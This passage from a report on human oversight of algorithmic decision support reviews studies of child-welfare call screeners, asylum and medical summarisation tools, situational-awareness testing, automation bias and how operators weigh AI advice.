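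In a third test, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two models. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used only four facts that participants could easily interpret, such as the year of construction. The other also used two that the researchers had disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". By their measure, the model with the disguised facts had more to add to people's own guesses, an advantage the researchers had built into the task. It reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, against 6.0 for the other model, a tiny difference. When the screen also highlighted the facts that added most to people's guesses, as a kind of explanation, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points.

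*ComplLLM* (2026) later applied the measure to written documents. It trains a language model to point out facts in a text that the decision-maker has not used, with the value of this complementary information as the training target. The model could point a caseworker to an overlooked sentence in a file, but it would also be one more program determining which facts the caseworker notices.

### Call screeners who received wrong scores

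The Allegheny hotline provides a rare test of independent information in real decisions. After the tool went live, the county discovered that a technical fault had made some database queries for the tool's inputs wrongly return zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The workers did not know about the fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared the workers' decisions with both the correct scores and the scores shown. Their data covered 11,802 reports, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate. The decisions followed the correct scores, which the workers never saw, more closely than the scores on their screens.

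The clearest result is that workers more often ordered investigations of families whose risk the tool had underestimated. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated cases for investigation and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case or provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases and in 15% of the others, so the additional investigations were not simply random.

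Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. For most of the range, they treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones. The exception was at the top, where the tool labelled a report a "mandatory" investigation and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Workers often overrode this label, investigating 66% of all the reports that carried it and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

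The hotline workers heard the call and could open the county's records, where the correct history was still available. They had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues name these three advantages as likely reasons for the result, and they ask whether staff hired after the tool's introduction would do as well.

The screen showed the workers only a score, not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues see two possible effects of listing the inputs as well. A worker might have spotted the fault by seeing a zero where there should have been several earlier reports. But workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records, so they would have seen only the false zeros that the model used.

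The study used past decisions, so it cannot separate the effect of the call from the effects of the records or of experience. It judged correctness by the score the tool would have given without the fault, which can also be wrong. Its check on outcomes covers only the families that workers chose to investigate, so it has the same partial verification problem. Still, it studied trained people making real decisions, and it shows that operators can catch serious errors without an explanation if they have other information about the case.

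### How people combine advice with what they know

People who have independent information may not use it well. Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time. They called this naïve advice-weighting.

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas, but the manager expects 140 because a festival is coming to town. Averaging the two gives 120, which is too low if the algorithm has no data on the festival. The next week, the algorithm predicts sales of 100 raincoats and the manager guesses 140 on a hunch. The average is again 120, but this time it is too high. The manager should have raised the algorithm's prediction a lot in the first week and accepted it in the second.

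In the first of three online experiments, participants saw an algorithm's predictions of demand for 20 products and then made their own. They tended to average the two using fixed weights, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants which features the algorithm used but not how it worked, and error fell by 25%. Participants could then tell which of their own facts were new and avoid double-counting the rest. In the third, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only because of information it lacked, and error fell by 34%.

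*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking them only how far to adjust the algorithm's forecast because of information it lacks. Asking for the adjustment led to more accurate predictions. A person who makes a complete forecast has to reprocess all the data the algorithm has already used, which adds random errors. The advantage shrinks when people are also inconsistent in judging the information only they have, and it disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster.

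People in these experiments had to predict a number and received private facts relevant to it. But a doctor or caseworker often has to work out first whether an impression is a fact.

### When more detail hides the error

An operator can be shown the facts of the case, the features and the way the model combines them. The best-known experiments on this question suggest that the operator should not see all three.

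Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments on estimating the prices of New York flats (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Everyone who worked with a model saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms, and nearly the same predicted price. The researchers varied whether the model used all eight facts or only two, and whether participants could see the weight it gave to each fact.

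In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who had help from a model estimated the prices of ordinary flats better than those who had none, but they would have done better still by copying the model. Participants who saw a model that used two facts, along with its weights, were best at guessing what it would predict. However, they followed it no more closely than other participants followed a model that used eight facts and hid its weights.

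The researchers also included flats that the model was bound to misjudge. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model did worse than people without one, and seeing the weights made their estimates even worse. Whether the model used two facts or eight had no strong effect on how well participants noticed its mistakes. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, produced similar results.

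One explanation is that the weights overloaded participants. Every version showed the number of bathrooms, but the weights added a column of figures to study, and participants may have overlooked how odd the flat was. Two further experiments fit this explanation. When 1,000 people priced every flat on their own before seeing the model, the harm from seeing the weights disappeared. In the last experiment, with 800 people, the harm returned, except among those told that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers did not directly measure where participants were looking, so overload is the likely cause but has not been proven.

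These findings are a serious objection to filling the operator's screen with information, but they do not support hiding the facts of the case. The experiments tested ways of presenting a model to people pricing flats, all of whom already had the facts about each flat, including the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. The participants were also members of the public, not professionals with years of practice.

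They also fit better with the work of Balakrishnan and colleagues than they first appear to. Knowing which facts a model uses helps a person decide whether a private fact is new. A figure such as $350,000 per bathroom shows instead how the model weighs a fact, and takes more effort to apply. Participants in the demand experiment also had private information, while those pricing flats had none. An operator may need a short list of the score's inputs much more than an account of how the model weighed them.

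### Summaries as a filter on facts

Summarizing case files is the obvious way to reduce overload, and it works by leaving facts out. A program that does this filters facts the way a threshold filters cases. Its omissions are just as hard to notice, because a caseworker reading a fluent summary has no sign that anything is missing.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools, one that summarises interview transcripts and one that searches and summarises policy documents about the applicant's country of origin. Together they can shape what the caseworker knows about both the applicant and the danger at home. The pilot of the interview tool logged 334 cases handled with summaries and 95 without, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, which reproduces a minister's written answer. A March 2026 answer, in Parallel Parliament's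 *Asylum* (2026), gives the time saved as 23 minutes per transcript, or 32%, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to about 49.

Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers used it. The Home Office reported that 9% were inaccurate or lacked some references to the transcript, and it removed these from the pilot. The pilot therefore did not measure how many faulty summaries caseworkers would have caught themselves. If the same share reached caseworkers in ordinary use, about one claim in eleven would have a defective summary.

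A caseworker can verify a statement in a summary by following its reference to the right passage, but has to read the whole transcript to find an omission, which uses up the 23 minutes the summary saved. Checking is harder still because many applicants speak through an interpreter or in a second language. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critique by a British campaign group, warns that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English adds risks of inaccuracy and misinterpretation. Small discrepancies can matter a great deal because the decision may depend on whether the caseworker believes the applicant.

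In November 2025 the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that all asylum decision-makers had access to the policy search tool and that the interview tool would follow in the new year (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2025). Asked in April 2026 how his department was monitoring early use, he replied that the interview tool followed the "human in the loop" principle and that caseworkers could not use it to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). But a caseworker who makes every decision can still rely on a summary that lacks the decisive fact.

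Medicine has better measurements of what summaries leave out. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in consultation notes written by language models. The models invented or distorted something in 1.47% of sentences, and the omission rate was 3.45%. A doctor cannot find an omission by reading the note. Changes to the instructions and the workflow reduced the number of serious errors.

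Doctors leave facts out too, so a fair test compares the software with them. In *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to rate both kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays without knowing which were the software's. The raters found no difference in overall quality, but they judged the software's summaries more concise and less complete, with an average of 2.9 errors against 1.8 for the doctors'.

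A doctor who writes a discharge summary has usually met the patient, so a colleague can ask the doctor about something the summary does not mention. When software writes the summary, the colleague has to go back to the record to find what is missing, and has no reason to do so unless something in the summary looks wrong.

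## Testing whether the operator knows enough

A good way to test whether a discharge summary told a doctor enough is to ask the doctor about the patient and compare the answers with the facts. Asking whether the summary was sufficient would reveal little, because a doctor can feel fully informed after reading an incomplete one.

Psychologists have tested the situational awareness of pilots and air traffic controllers since the 1980s. They mainly use three methods, which can give the same operator very different scores.

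### Freezing, timing and self-rating

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, the experimenter stops a simulation without warning and blanks the screens. The operator then answers questions such as how many aircraft are in the sector, or which two will come too close if nobody intervenes. The experimenter can check each answer against the simulator's record of the true state.

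The usual objection to SAGAT is that it relies on memory. An operator may fail to recall a number they could have read off the screen in a second. The pauses might also disturb the work, although they had no measurable effect on performance in Endsley's early tests with fighter pilots. Researchers use SAGAT mostly in simulators because real situations, such as a patient's condition, can't be paused.

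The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed for air traffic control in the 1990s, leaves the screens on and the task running. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when ready, and answers with the displays in view. A fast, correct answer means the operator knew the fact or knew where to find it. The delay before accepting is a rough measure of workload. But the questions add to the operator's work, and they can draw attention to something the operator had neglected. A busy operator may also put off a question during a difficult moment, when the answer would have been most informative.

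With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor developed for aircrew, operators rate themselves after the task. The short version has three ratings: the demand that the situation placed on their attention, the supply of attention they had available, and their understanding of the situation. The score is:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

A SART score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply, so an operator who rates these 6, 5 and 4 scores 5. The method is inexpensive and works after real shifts as well as simulated ones, but operators cannot lower their ratings for facts they don't know exist. *A Comparative Analysis of SAGAT and SART for Evaluations of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, Selcon, Hardiman and Croft, 1998) found that pilots' self-ratings correlated with how confident they felt, but not with their SAGAT scores. Operators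 with high self-ratings and low SAGAT scores are a particular worry for oversight because they see no reason to check anything.

Endsley's 2021 review found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance about equally well, but that SAGAT was better at detecting differences between the conditions researchers compared. Endsley invented SAGAT, so an independent comparison would carry more weight. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and recommend combining awareness and trust measures with records of behaviour and brain activity. Brain activity can show that an operator is overloaded, but not whether they understand the situation at sea correctly.

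### A test of "enough"

These methods measure how much an operator knows, but an organisation also has to determine how much is enough. *Position* (2026), a paper on human-centred AI, proposes a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding of a task that people who use AI must retain for their oversight to remain meaningful. It also argues that training people to use AI tools does not directly solve the problem, because familiarity with an interface does not improve their reasoning about the subject.

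Applying such a threshold requires a list of the facts the operator must know. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) argues that designers need to analyze precisely what the operator must perceive and understand, because otherwise the display may lack those elements and cause errors later. The National Academies note that there are established methods for defining these requirements for each role. They add that it is not enough for someone on the team to have a piece of information if the member who needs it does not.

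In a workable test, the tester lists the facts the decision requires, marks which ones the display supplies, and questions operators on all of them, including those the display lacks. A fact belongs on the list if a different answer would change the best action or how far the operator should trust another fact on the list.

In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), for example, participants in a simulated military mission commanded a convoy travelling through hostile territory while drones searched for missile launchers. At one point the convoy was about to enter an unscanned stretch of the main road, but drones had already scanned and cleared another route. The commander could hold the convoy, call in a surveillance aircraft or reroute, and rerouting was best.

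Suppose a launcher has moved within range of the other route since the scan. The experimenter freezes the simulation and questions the commander.

| What the decision requires | What the display shows | Commander's answer | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the convoy reaches the unscanned stretch | Two minutes | Two minutes | Two minutes |
| Has a drone scanned the main road ahead? | No | No | No |
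| Has a drone scanned the other route? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can a launcher hit the other route now? | No launcher marked | No | Yes |
| How old is the scan of the other route? | Nothing | About a minute | 15 minutes |
| Will the convoy come under fire if it reroutes? | Nothing | No | Yes |

The display shows four of the six items, and the commander reports all four exactly as shown. An experimenter who graded the commander against the display would give a perfect score. But the commander has only three of the six items right when compared with the true state, and is about to send the convoy into missile range.

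A test of whether the operator knows enough must score answers against the actual situation rather than the display. The display can be wrong or incomplete, and a test that uses it as the answer key measures only how well the operator reads it. Ordinary simulators usually display the simulated situation correctly, so both ways of scoring give the same result. To test oversight, the experimenter therefore has to make the display wrong on purpose.

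Which answers are wrong matters more than the total score. A commander who got everything right except the launcher and its consequences would still give the wrong order. Recording "I don't know" separately from a wrong answer also helps, because a commander who knows that the scan's age is missing can ask for a new scan.

The pattern of errors points to the cause. If operators get a fact wrong even though the display shows it correctly, they may be overloaded, badly trained or looking at a poor layout. If they get a fact wrong because the display lacks it, they need a source for it. If they repeat a false reading from the display, they need independent information, because a clearer screen would only make them more confident in the error. The National Academies describe a case of this last problem in which an adversary quietly alters the data entering a military system, which damages the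 awareness of the people relying on it.

#### Two summaries that agree

Narayanan and Feigh, in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, designed an experiment in which the display was often wrong. Participants managed disaster relief in a city after a storm by placing food and a generator on a grid. Two AI agents each suggested a location. To avoid overloading the participants, the agents also merged the maps of flooding and forbidden zones into one condensed map.

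In one version, the agents processed the raw maps in the same way and presented identical condensed maps, which were wrong in six of the 12 tasks. A participant who described such a map perfectly would still have had a false picture of the city. In the other version, each agent produced its own map, and one was again wrong in six tasks, but the conflict between the two maps gave participants a sign of the error. Agreement between two summaries is weak evidence that they are correct if both come from the same source by the same method.

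The researchers also explained to some participants, but not others, how the agents' maps could be inconsistent. Participants who got the explanation made better placements over time, without working more slowly or reporting a heavier load. They also judged the two agents' relative competence more accurately when the agents conflicted. Participants who didn't get the explanation were more vigilant. Watching everything was reasonable because they had less idea where errors came from, but it is tiring to keep up through a long shift.

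#### Objections to testing what one person knows

A pilot does not have to know everything about the aircraft. When a pilot lowers the wing flaps for landing, other parts of the system make detailed adjustments for weight and angle. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* describes a theory by Stanton and colleagues (2006) in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people and machines. In this theory, who holds a fact matters little as long as the right information reaches the right person or machine at the right time.

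This is a good reason to keep the list short and to accept answers the operator can quickly look up. SPAM questions suit such items better than SAGAT questions. But the theory is less useful when the system's information is false, which is when oversight matters most. The commander in the example had no reason to look up the scan's age and nowhere to find it.

An operator who passes the test may still make a bad decision. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* points out that good decision-makers often decide badly when their awareness is wrong or incomplete, and that people with perfect awareness can still fail because they are badly trained or unable to act. The test can therefore show that an operator knows too little to be an effective safeguard, but it cannot show that an operator who knows enough will be effective.

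#### Finding the true answers outside a simulator

In real work, nobody has a complete record of the correct answers. To establish them, a hospital can have a second clinician examine the patient, order another test or wait for the outcome. It can also add cases with known answers to the normal workload, as long as it removes them before they affect care. Testers should ask about how the system filters cases as well as about the cases it flags. For example, they could ask a nurse which patients on the ward the sepsis model cannot score. A nurse who thinks no alert means low risk would fail this question, even if they knew every alert on the screen.

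The number of questions matters too. If operators answer all 20 questions about one item correctly, their true success rate could still be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05. To rule out a rate below 95%, the tester needs 59 correct answers in a row. These figures assume the answers are independent, so 59 answers from one attentive nurse are weak evidence about the other nurses on the ward.

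### Out of the loop

People may also know less about a task because a machine does it for them. Operators who have stopped doing the work themselves struggle to take over when automation fails, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. They may have lost practice, stopped watching closely, or stopped getting the feedback that comes from doing the task.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this with a car-navigation task. Participants got different amounts of help from an expert system, an early kind of AI that follows rules written by people. In some conditions they chose with its advice, and in the most automated one it chose for them. Then the system failed, and participants had to decide alone.

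After the failure, participants who had used full automation took longer to make decisions and had lower situational awareness. They could still report the basic facts but had a poorer understanding of what those facts meant, so a test that asked only about facts on the screen would have missed the loss. These effects were smaller with intermediate levels of automation. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the information to passively receiving it.

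Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this tradeoff the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The losses became more likely when automation moved from helping people analyse information to selecting an action for them.

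The National Academies make a similar distinction. They conclude that AI that helps people understand events, especially by combining large and varied sets of data, is least likely to cause out-of-the-loop problems. AI that recommends decisions may be useful if people can easily understand the basis for its advice. Endsley chaired the committee that wrote this, so it does not independently confirm her earlier work. A bad filter or summary can also mislead an operator who uses AI only for analysis, because it distorts the information before anyone selects an action.

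Some researchers doubt that the trade-off holds for trained professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested nuclear power plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the predicted pattern. Nuclear operators work in crews, with long training and written procedures, unlike students doing a simple laboratory task. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that year that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect.

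A fair test would need professional operators and automation that clearly improves routine work and then fails. Without the routine improvement, there would be no benefit to weigh against the loss when the automation fails. The existing evidence indicates a real risk, especially when software also selects the action, but a hospital or court could not use it to estimate the size of that risk for its own staff.

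The kind of failure also matters. When the expert system in Endsley and Kiris's task stopped working, participants knew they had to take over. A decision-support system that gives wrong advice usually keeps running, so the operator must first notice the failure. In shipping, Zhang and colleagues found that people's unsafe actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They describe one kind of remote operator who stays on standby until the ship's system explicitly requests help. This operator will get no request if the system fails to detect its own error.

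### Marks that draw the eye

A system can also change what operators know about a case without removing any information from the screen. A box, an arrow or a flashing label draws operators' attention to one place, leaving them less time to look elsewhere.

In *Target Cueing in Visual Search*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999) had participants search simulated terrain for military targets while also monitoring a display. Cues pointed to some of the targets, and they helped participants find the targets they expected. But occasionally the scene also contained a nuclear device, which mattered more than any other target and had no cue. Participants were more likely to overlook it when a cue was pointing to something else. This effect was smaller with a hand-held display than with a helmet-mounted one.

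The participants could see everything they needed, so a list of the facts on the screen would not have predicted the result. A test of whether the operator knows enough should therefore include questions about important things that are not marked.

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, tracked people's eyes during a similar task. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious places on an image. The 47 participants, who had no medical training, looked for a target in visual noise that loosely resembled a medical scan. For some participants, the software marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors.

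In the first experiment, the software's marks improved overall performance, but participants missed unmarked targets more often than people who searched without marks. In the second, the software was meant to help participants identify objects rather than locate them, and it neither clearly improved nor clearly worsened performance. In both experiments, participants with the software looked at a smaller part of the image.

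Marks can raise the total number of targets found while making people worse at catching what the software missed. Suppose, in an invented example, that a reader finds 70% of all tumours alone. Software then marks 75% of the tumours, and the reader finds 85% of the marked ones. The total is better than before as long as the reader also finds more than 25% of the unmarked tumours:

0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 25% = 70%

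If the reader finds 40% of the tumours the software leaves unmarked, the total found rises to about 74%, so the software would look better in a study of overall accuracy. But the share of the software's misses that the reader catches would have fallen from 70% to 40%, assuming the unmarked tumours are no harder to see than the others. Both figures matter to a hospital that relies on its readers as a safeguard.

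*Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a related problem among professional readers. Twenty readers viewed 60 sets of mammograms with the software's output, and 19 others viewed the same sets without it. Half the sets contained cancer, and the software was wrong on an unusually large share of those cancers. The readers with the software detected fewer cancers overall, and the difference was greatest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly.

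The researchers chose the cases to study software failure, so the result does not mean that marks lower detection in ordinary screening. The software was also far older than the systems in the Swedish and Danish programmes, and different readers took part in the two conditions. But the study suggests that experience does not fully protect readers from missing what the software fails to mark.

### Guiding attention in simulated drone missions

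Cues can also correct an operator's attention. In *Eyes on the Mission*, an eye tracker followed each convoy commander's gaze. If the commander failed to notice a critical change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the system showed a message, changed a colour or made a box blink. It gave no cue if the commander was already looking at the right place.

The participants were 25 volunteers from military student groups, with an average age of 22. Each completed one mission with the cues and one without, in varying order. The score combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. Scores were higher with the cues, and the difference was statistically significant.

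The order of the missions complicates this result. Participants who began without the cues did much better in their second mission, with the cues. Those who began with the cues showed no clear difference between the two missions. Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues may work best for people who already know the task. Practice is a simpler explanation, because it would add to the benefit of the cues when they came second and cancel it when they came first. If so, the cues helped about as much as one round of practice. The experiment is too small to separate the two explanations with confidence.

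The cues did not clearly speed up the first decision after an interruption. For complex decisions, the median time was 7 seconds with the cues and 11 without, but the times varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. For simple decisions, the median was 5 seconds with the cues and 4 without.

The eye-tracking results also show why the time operators spend looking at something is a poor measure of what they know. Participants without the cues looked at the convoy's health bar for longer than those with them, about 19 seconds against 13. The researchers attribute this to the convoy being in worse condition, which gave participants more to worry about. Asking operators afterwards what had helped them would also have provided little useful information, because 88% of participants reported not noticing the cues at all.

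*Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, 2026), a follow-up study, compared visual cues alone with visual cues plus beeps and spoken messages. All 35 participants, again from military student groups, had cues in both missions, so the study can show whether adding sound helped, but not whether cues were better than no cues.

With sound, participants noticed 64.3% of major events before the system cued them, compared with 45.8% without it. Sound may have made them generally more alert, but the researchers did not measure alertness. Mission scores were also about nine points higher with sound on a 100-point scale. The score result is fragile because it only just reached statistical significance, in a model the researchers selected from many possible combinations of eye-movement measures.

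Noticing more events did not make the commanders act sooner. The system also cued participants who had seen an event but failed to respond, and it gave cues about equally often in both conditions. The researchers suggest that future systems should recommend actions as well as point out events. That might speed up decisions, but the software would then be selecting actions as well as guiding attention. Onnasch and colleagues found greater losses from automation failures when the automation selects actions.

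What an aid highlights also matters. *Eyes on the Mission* describes an earlier experiment by Frame and colleagues (2022) with two aids for analysing military scenes. One highlighted every person and vehicle, and the other highlighted only the most relevant objects, including less obvious ones such as weapons and gas canisters. People identified the essential objects better with the selective aid. Such an aid needs a designer or a program that can identify in advance what will be relevant.

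Both drone-mission experiments met that condition, because the researchers had listed the critical events beforehand and the simulator reported each one correctly. Neither tested false cues or an important event that the system was not designed to recognise. Their findings are therefore compatible with those of the experiment with the nuclear device, since cues can help operators notice the events designers expected while making them less likely to notice others.

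## Why operators accept or override a recommendation

An operator who has noticed the right facts still has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. Operators let the system's errors through if they follow recommendations too readily, and add their own if they override too readily.

### Four outcomes

Advice can be correct or incorrect, and the operator can follow or reject it:

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
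|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is incorrect | Automation bias | Correct override |

For example, a tool might flag a bright patch on a head scan as bleeding. If the patch is blood, a radiologist who reports a bleed has used the tool correctly, and one who dismisses the flag has rejected correct advice. If it is calcium, reporting a bleed is automation bias and dismissing the flag is a correct override.

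Automation bias includes errors of commission, such as reporting calcium as blood because the tool flagged it, and errors of omission, such as missing a bleed because the tool raised no alert. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed the research and noted that most studies of clinical decision support showed better overall performance, but that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

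The four outcomes leave out what the operator thought before seeing the advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) adds that first judgement, which makes eight combinations. The first judgement matters because a radiologist who had already mistaken the calcium for blood would have made the same error without the tool. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of radiology residents, counted any answer that matched the software's wrong suggestion as automation bias. Such a count can include mistakes the residents would have made alone.

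Organisations often track the override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject. It shows how much operators rely on the system but not how well, a distinction that *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) builds into a formal framework. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 900 are correct:

| | Overrides | Wrong advice corrected | Correct advice rejected | Final decisions correct |
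|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 100 | 80 | 20 | 960 |
| Operator B | 100 | 10 | 90 | 820 |
| Operator C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Operators A and B both override 10% of recommendations, but A improves the system's performance while B makes it much worse. B performs exactly as well as someone who reverses 100 randomly chosen cases, and worse than Operator C, who approves every recommendation without reviewing any cases.

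In a yes-or-no decision, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. With a system that is wrong 10% of the time, the operator has to pick out cases where an error is at least five times as likely as usual. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the operator needs cases where an error is 50 times as likely. The better the system, the more an operator has to know to improve on it. (An override that is probably wrong can still be sensible if a miss would be far more costly than a false alarm.)

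### How much evidence the operator demands

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, gives a more exact account of how advice should affect a decision. An operator judges how strongly the evidence points to a true case and acts if it passes a cutoff. Where the cutoff should lie depends on how common true cases are and on the cost of each kind of error:

required evidence = (chance of no true case ÷ chance of a true case) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

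A "required evidence" ratio of 2 means the operator should act only on evidence that is at least twice as likely to appear in a true case as in any other case.

An alert makes it more likely that a case is true, so the operator should require less evidence to call a case true after an alert, and more when there is none. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives an example in which the operator and the aid are equally good at telling true cases from false ones. Half of all cases are true, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. The aid flags 79% of true cases and 42% of false ones.

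Without the aid, the required evidence is 0.5. An alert raises the chance of a true case from 50% to 65%, which lowers the required evidence to 0.27. The absence of an alert reduces the chance to 27% and raises the required evidence to 1.37, about five times as much. An operator who uses these cutoffs would get the following results:

| | Without the aid | After an alert | After no alert | With the aid, overall |
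|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases detected | 88% | 97% | 57% | 88% |
| False alarms among other cases | 58% | 79% | 21% | 45% |

The aid reduces false alarms, and the operator finds as many true cases overall as before. But the operator detects only 57% of the true cases that the aid fails to flag, compared with 88% of the same cases when working alone. This operator is making the best possible use of the advice, so the extra misses are not due to laziness or bias. Some errors of omission therefore result from using an aid sensibly, and an organisation cannot have operators who benefit fully from alerts and also check unflagged cases as if there were no aid.

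Filtering cases can also shift the cutoff reviewers use. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that when software sorts mammograms by risk, some reading lists contain far more cancers than usual, which may change how readily radiologists call a woman back without their noticing.

Meyer and Kuchar also calculated the highest accuracy that a person and an aid can achieve together. The figures here convert their results to percentages of correct decisions, assuming that half of all cases are true and both kinds of error are equally serious. If the person and the aid are each right 69% of the time, together they can reach about 74%. If the aid is right 84% of the time and the person 69%, they can reach about 85%. In that second case, the person adds less than one percentage point even with perfect use of the advice, and an operator who gives the aid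 too little weight will lower the joint accuracy towards 69%.

These figures assume that the operator's information and the aid's are independent, and that the aid gives only an alert or no alert. The possible gain would be even smaller if their information overlapped, and larger if the aid gave a graded score.

### Why better aids go to waste

People usually move their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the cutoff. Meyer and Kuchar cite examples from factory inspection, dental images and military target detection. In one early experiment, participants listened for a faint sound while a light signalled when the sound was likely. They gave the light too little weight, except when it was highly reliable.

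*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested whether the waste grows as aids improve. The researchers had 127 people do a detection task with and without an aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Participants with the aid always did worse than the best possible strategy would have allowed. They fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they most needed to depend on it.

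Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*. According to *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, a popular In-Mind article that cites their work, when a system is more accurate than a person, the two together usually do better than the person but worse than the system. The article reports this pattern in baggage screening, face matching and the detection of fake reviews, among other tasks.

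In-Mind suggests three reasons why operators override recommendations. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute something to it, and simply approving the system's output feels wrong to them. They underestimate the system's accuracy, even after seeing the statistics. They also trust advice more when they believe it comes from a person. Operators usually have no sign of which recommendations are wrong, and this simpler difficulty may matter as much.

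The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two improved on both when people alone outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

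One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when advice about it is wrong. If so, human oversight works best on tasks where people need the system least. But the meta-analysis measured average performance, usually weighting all errors equally. An organisation may want an operator mainly to prevent a few catastrophic errors, and an operator who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they catch those errors.

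### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how people respond to advice in a military task. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, out of 529 invited. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

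Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After their first answer, they usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. They also randomised whether the advice was correct.

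In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden. Participants then could not check the advice, so following a wrong recommendation did not show poor judgement. Kahn and colleagues therefore counted the four outcomes only in the five easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to find the right answer.

The public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. Those shares include rounds in which the AI's advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make this error of commission. The estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI.

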